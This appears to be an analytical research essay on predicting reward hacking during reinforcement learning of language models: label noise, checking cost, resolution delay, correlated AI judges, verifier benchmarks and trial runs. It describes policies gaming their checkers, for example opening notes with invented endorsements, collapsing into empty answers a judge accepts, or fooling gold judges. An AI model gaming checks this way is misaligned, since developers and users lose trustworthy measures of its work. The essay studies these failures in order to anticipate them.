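The researchers started with 10,000 questions and later added 100,000 that they generated automatically. On 1,265 later questions, the best version, which combined seven forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.190. The untrained model scored 0.215 and the market's prices scored 0.151. *Future-as-Label*, a follow-up, reports that training a 32-billion-parameter model improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error (the gap between stated probabilities and how often events happen).

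These questions took time to resolve, but the delay didn't create the problem in step 1 of the argument. An election has the same result whatever the model predicted, so an old result can score any new forecast exactly, even one unlike anything an earlier policy wrote, without a reward model's estimate. For these tasks, a long delay means that the training questions are old and the world may have changed since.

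The company could do the same with share tips, as long as its clients' trades are too small to move the price. It can't do so for most financial advice, because it knows what happened to clients who received the old notes but not what they would have done after reading different ones. Whether past outcomes can be used to score new outputs may therefore predict extremal failures better than the delay does.

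In *FutureWorld*, which waits for live questions to resolve, the model can search for information itself during training. Turtel and colleagues had to supply a fixed set of headlines, so their model couldn't learn what to look up.

### Overconfidence and noisy outcomes

Forecasting models can fail even when the resolution delay is already over. With the standard RLVR method, 39.3% of one model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Turtel and colleagues attribute this to dividing by the group's standard deviation when calculating each advantage.

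For example, suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, 90% and 100%. The honest forecast of 90% has the lower expected penalty, 0.09 compared with 0.10. But with only two forecasts in a group, the division always sets the advantage of the better-scoring forecast to +1 and the other's to −1. The 100% forecast scores better whenever the event happens, which is nine times out of ten, so its average advantage is +0.8, and training pushes the model toward certainty.

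Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were in the extreme ranges, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish. Adding penalties for such text reduced the problem. A developer who saw these failures on a slow task might blame the delay, but they came from combining noisy outcomes with a particular training method.

Late outcomes are often noisier, because more unrelated events can affect them. Whether this noise hides the effect of advice depends on the advice. Suppose a portfolio's return varies by 15 percentage points from year to year, independently each year. The random variation grows with the square root of time, so it reaches about 75 points over 25 years. If a note saves the client a single fee worth 1 point, detecting the benefit takes 25 times as many clients after 25 years as after one. If the note adds 1 point every year, the benefit grows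 to 25 points, and detecting it takes only one twenty-fifth as many clients after 25 years as after one.

So a slow task may have more or less label noise than a fast one. A comparison between the two has to account for this, because label noise can also make the fall in gold reward easier to see.

### How to vary the delay alone

No published study seems to have varied only the delay while tracking the gold reward. Wolf and colleagues tracked the gold reward but changed how the rounds worked, while Liang and colleagues changed what the raters knew. The forecasting studies used outcomes that don't depend on the policy's answers, so they couldn't have tested the main argument even if they had compared different delays.

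Researchers could run such an experiment without waiting years by using a gold model and holding back each of its labels for a set number of training steps, say 100 in one run and 1,000 in another. Both runs would need the same number of labels, amount of noise and training speed. If the claim is right, the gold reward should peak earlier in the run with the longer delay.

A third run could use the longer delay but train at a tenth of the speed, so that the policy moves about as far between corrections as in the first run. If the first and third runs produced the same curve, how far the policy moves between corrections would explain the result, and also knowing the delay wouldn't improve the forecast.

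## Whether measures taken before training predict its result

An experiment could vary the delay alone by holding back labels. Developers can't do that with real tasks, where label noise, checking cost and resolution delay tend to occur together. They also have to measure these before training, using outputs from a policy that training will change, and often with judges that make the same mistakes as each other.

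### Noise, cost and delay cause one another

If a proper review of an investment note costs $86, the company will be tempted to hurry its reviewers, and hurried reviewers make more mistakes. If outcomes take years, somebody has to pay to track the clients, and more unrelated events affect the results.

Label noise also raises the cost of checking, because reducing it can take more reviewers. Suppose one reviewer is wrong 20% of the time. Three reviewers who err independently and take a majority vote are wrong 10.4% of the time, but they cost $258. A task's level of label noise therefore depends on how much is spent on checking, so one developer could report 20% noise and another 10% for the same task.

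*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that weak judges remain a common choice partly because strong ones cost substantially more to run. Policies in that study also exploited the weak judge more. If other developers choose judges the same way, exploitation will correlate with both high checking cost and high label noise, and the correlation won't show which one matters.

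Suppose researchers collect 100 tasks, half of them expensive to check. The checks are noisy on 40 of the 50 expensive tasks and on 10 of the 50 cheap ones. Whatever the checking cost, policies learn to exploit the checker on 60% of tasks with noisy checks and 10% of the others. They therefore exploit it on 50% of the expensive tasks and 20% of the cheap ones.

A developer who knows only the checking cost can use that difference. But it doesn't support the idea that cost predicts exploitation while noise predicts something else, because in this example the difference comes entirely from noise. To test that idea, the researchers would need expensive tasks with accurate checks and cheap tasks with noisy ones. Their collection has only 20 of these, and a similar collection of ten tasks would have about two.

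### Two tasks with the same scores

Two tasks can also match on all three measures and still turn out differently. Suppose the company trains one policy to write notes about bonds and another to write notes about funds. On both tasks, a proper review costs $86 and results arrive after 30 days. At the start, half of each policy's notes are good. The automatic checker accepts every good note and a fifth of the bad ones, so it mislabels 10% of notes, and Youden's J is 0.8.

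On the bond task, the checker has no data on one issuer in five and accepts any note about those issuers. The client's question determines the issuer, so the policy can't choose to write about the ones without data. It learns nothing about those issuers, because every note about them passes, but it can learn from the rest. If all its notes on the rest become good and its notes on the issuers without data stay at 50% good, 90% of its notes will be good overall.

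On the fund task, the checker accepts any note that opens with an invented endorsement from a famous investor. At the start of training, one note in ten opens this way, and all of these are bad. Other notes pass 56% of the time, so early training makes the endorsement more common. If it spreads to every note, they will all pass and none will be good.

The company could have seen the difference by reading the notes that the checker got wrong. The share of wrong verdicts, the price of a review and the delay don't reveal it.

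### Better policies make mistakes that are harder to catch

A checker's error rate depends on whose outputs it checks. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without a reference answer. To keep the comparison fair, they measured error detection only on problems that every model sometimes got wrong. On mathematics, a Qwen2.5-72B judge rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Judges recognized correct solutions only slightly better as the solver got stronger.

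The researchers' case studies suggest a reason. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, which the judge could notice, but when strong models made an early mistake, they argued consistently from it.

Label noise can hide this change. Suppose a policy improves from 30% correct to 80% correct, while the share of wrong answers its judge rejects falls from 68% to 17%. If the judge accepts 95% of correct answers throughout, its share of wrong verdicts falls from 24% to 21% because there are fewer wrong answers, even though J falls from 0.63 to 0.12. A developer who tracked only label noise would think the judge had improved slightly.

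Using a more expensive judge doesn't always help either. On natural-language reasoning problems, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o and a small Qwen model judge answers from the strongest solver in that comparison. Both judges rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers, and the Qwen model rejected more than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o did slightly better overall only because it was better at recognizing correct answers.

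These results compare different models, not one policy at different stages of training. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured the same decline during reinforcement learning for checkers that use a reference answer. There is some evidence for other rewards. In one run they describe, the reward came from the policy's own majority answer. After roughly 260 steps, the share of rewards that were correct had fallen from about 80% to 48%, while the proxy reward kept rising.

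With majority voting, the measured noise also depends on whether a developer counts wrong labels or wrong rewards. In another study in their survey, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer rarely matched the wrong majority and so correctly earned nothing. Label noise was therefore 63% and reward noise 8%. Reward noise presumably grows once the policy settles on one answer per question, because its wrong answers then match the majority.

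For AI judges that use rubrics, the trend depended on the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured the share of newly credited criteria for which a panel of stronger models rejected the judge's credit. Gupta and Joshi report that this share rose from 39% to 65% during training under a weak medical judge. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

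Gupta and Joshi also describe a programming study in which weak tests wrongly passed some programs, but the amount of undeserved reward did not increase over 800 steps. A measurement taken before training therefore predicted later errors well in that study, but poorly under the weak medical judge.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers usually estimate label noise from how often judges agree, which works only if the judges err independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far AI judges are from independence. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct.

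The judges' errors had an average correlation φ of 0.39. For k judges, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The nine judges therefore had 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation φ could not raise that number above 1/φ, about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

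Correlation this strong badly distorts an estimate of label noise. Each judge was wrong on roughly 32% of items. On a yes-or-no task, two judges with that error rate and correlation would agree 73% of the time. Applying the usual formula to that agreement rate would give an estimated label noise of 16%, half the true figure.

Some of the items were ambiguous, so a judge that disagreed with the majority may not always have been wrong. But ambiguity can't fully explain why the judges' errors were correlated. The nine judges amounted to only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and to 1.99 on a different test with definite answers. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors more correlated. Kohli estimates that ten human labels amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, so people share mistakes too, though less than the judges do.

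*SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to validate e-commerce labels, found similar dependence among its judges, with 21 configurations amounting to about 2.6 effective votes. Its panel still beat every individual judge, whereas Kohli's panel barely beat its best member on one dataset and lost to it on the others. Pooling correlated judges can help, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

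Shared mistakes are a problem for the hypothesis because they lower the noise estimate and are also more likely to follow a pattern that a policy could learn. On the items that all nine judges got wrong, more than half of their answers were "contradiction", which was the correct answer to only 16.5% of items overall. A company could measure low label noise, forecast a small regressional effect, and then train a policy that exploits a flaw every judge shares.

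The same problem affects experiments that use an AI model as the gold judge. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained under reasoning judges. These policies produced outputs that also fooled the gold judge, and they won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

### Accuracy on a fixed set of outputs

If the three measures are unreliable, perhaps a developer should test the checker itself. Most research on testing checkers tries to predict how good the trained policy will be, which is easier than predicting which Goodhart effect will occur.

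The simplest test is accuracy on a fixed set of examples. *RewardBench 2* (2025) mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the score correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling. It predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Among the 17 reward models tested that way, very low scores went with worse policies, but scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good ones. When the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy.

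Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer one explanation. A reward model can rank outputs perfectly but give nearly the same score to all those the policy is likely to produce, which leaves the policy little to learn from. The researchers call the spread of these scores "reward variance" and prove that learning must be slow when it is low. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement is ten times higher.

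Researchers tested six reward models on one policy, after putting the scores on a common scale. One model was perfectly accurate, but they had deliberately squeezed its scores together.

| Measured before training | Correlation with true gain after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other outputs | −0.51 |
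| Variance and accuracy averaged | 0.94 |

The negative correlations are partly due to the artificial reward model, and Razin and colleagues say that accuracy isn't always a bad sign. Variance is also an imperfect predictor. In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest gain in proxy reward but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate. Variance is also a better guide to how fast a policy improves than to whether it will later overoptimize. The best reward model differed from one starting policy to another, so no ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

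Accuracy is also a poor predictor of the curve's shape. In a study of reward models trained on randomly flipped labels, Wen and colleagues compared pairs of gold and proxy models with similar accuracy. Under best-of-n, the gold score hardly fell when the gold model was trained on clean labels, but it fell for nearly every proxy when 15% of the gold model's training labels were flipped.

Among verifiers that compare answers with a reference, accuracy may at least separate usable ones from harmful ones. *VerifyBench* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with five verifiers. Those that were 92% and 95% accurate on its standard test produced clear gains, while weaker AI judges could leave the policy worse than before training. Five verifiers are too few to show how accurate a verifier must be to be usable.

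The choice of test set can also change which checker ranks higher. On the standard set, a rule-based checker called math-verify was 67% accurate and the small model Qwen3-4B was 92% accurate. On a harder set, built from answers that strong models disagreed about, math-verify scored 76% and Qwen3-4B scored 72%. According to its paper, the benchmark also can't identify reward hacking.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) shows why that limitation matters. Its researchers used a specially trained verifier that did well on fixed examples. After about 450 training iterations, the verifier's rewards diverged sharply from those of GPT-4o, which served as the gold judge, and training eventually collapsed. Rewards from the untrained version of the verifier and from a rule-based verifier stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout. The extra training that improved the verifier's accuracy apparently also created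 a weakness.

### Errors on the policy's own outputs

Since the checker's errors depend on which model wrote the outputs, it seems sensible to test the checker on the policy being trained. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting its false positives and false negatives on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training. This would reveal a decline like the one Zhou and colleagues found between weak and strong solvers.

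Accuracy measured on the policy's own outputs has a mixed record as a predictor of the result. When Wen and colleagues rebuilt their accuracy test using only responses from the model they were going to optimize, the rank correlation between accuracy and the result rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for reinforcement learning but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. Razin and colleagues' accuracy figure for the policy's own outputs was a worse predictor than either.

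Rare exploits are the main difficulty. If one note in 1,000 contains a phrase that always passes, a review of 200 notes has only an 18% chance of including one. Training could still make the phrase common later. Repeating the review at five points in training would cost $86,000 and give the company more chances to find the phrase, but this would be monitoring the training run rather than predicting its result.

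An early audit can predict a checker's mistakes when they are common enough to find, but those mistakes may not damage the policy. In the study of weak programming tests, 16 sample programs per task were enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the undeserved reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, however, the errors had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points while barely changing accuracy on new problems.

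### The first steps of training

Another option is a short trial run. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* measured how soon the training reward levels off, defined as the first step where it reaches 99% of its maximum. With eight mathematics problems and correct labels, a small Qwen mathematics model took 302 steps and a Llama model of 3 billion parameters took 55. By the time its reward levelled off, the Qwen model had gained 29.7 points on a standard mathematics test, while the Llama model had gained 10.8 by the time its own did.

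The researchers then replaced some of the correct answers in a larger training set with each model's most common wrong answer. Having up to 30% of labels wrong made little difference in most cases. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels wrong. Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse once 50% were wrong. In general, the combinations of model and subject that had leveled off sooner tolerated less noise.

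The study links early leveling-off to memorization. Llama's training reward on mathematics followed almost the same curve whatever share of the labels was wrong, so the model was apparently learning wrong answers as easily as right ones. Its correct answers also came with reasoning that didn't support them more often than Qwen's did. The variety of Llama's answers didn't predict the problem, since they were more varied than Qwen's.

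In a further experiment on the same subject, the researchers gave a Llama base model about 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text, then trained it on worked reasoning. With 70% of labels wrong, this model improved during reinforcement learning, while the standard instruction-tuned Llama model did not. Label noise, checking cost and resolution delay were the same for both, so none of them could have predicted the difference.

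The leveling-off point has weaknesses as a forecast:

- Its definition uses the maximum reward over the whole run, so a developer knows it for certain only afterwards.
- The study measured it with correct labels, which a developer with a noisy task may not have.
- It doesn't separate all the cases. A Qwen model on graph problems leveled off at step 150, and another on science at step 161, yet the study counts only science among the subjects on which Qwen tolerates heavy noise.

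Checking whether the reasoning supports the answer also has problems. An AI judge did the checking and gave every model high marks on science, so the marks alone couldn't explain why some models learned more than others.

Trial runs can also end too soon to reveal a failure. In the same study, a Qwen model rewarded for matching its own majority answer improved on science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that planted eight biases in AI judges. Policies never exploited two of the biases and began to exploit the other six after between 68 and 478 steps, so a 50-step trial would have shown no exploitation.

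Any early measurement may also be limited in what it can predict. In another experiment from their survey, researchers trained a policy on mathematics against the same judge ten times, with a different random seed each time. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. The task, the judge and the starting policy were the same in all ten runs, so a forecast based on them could at best have given each run a 50% chance of collapse.
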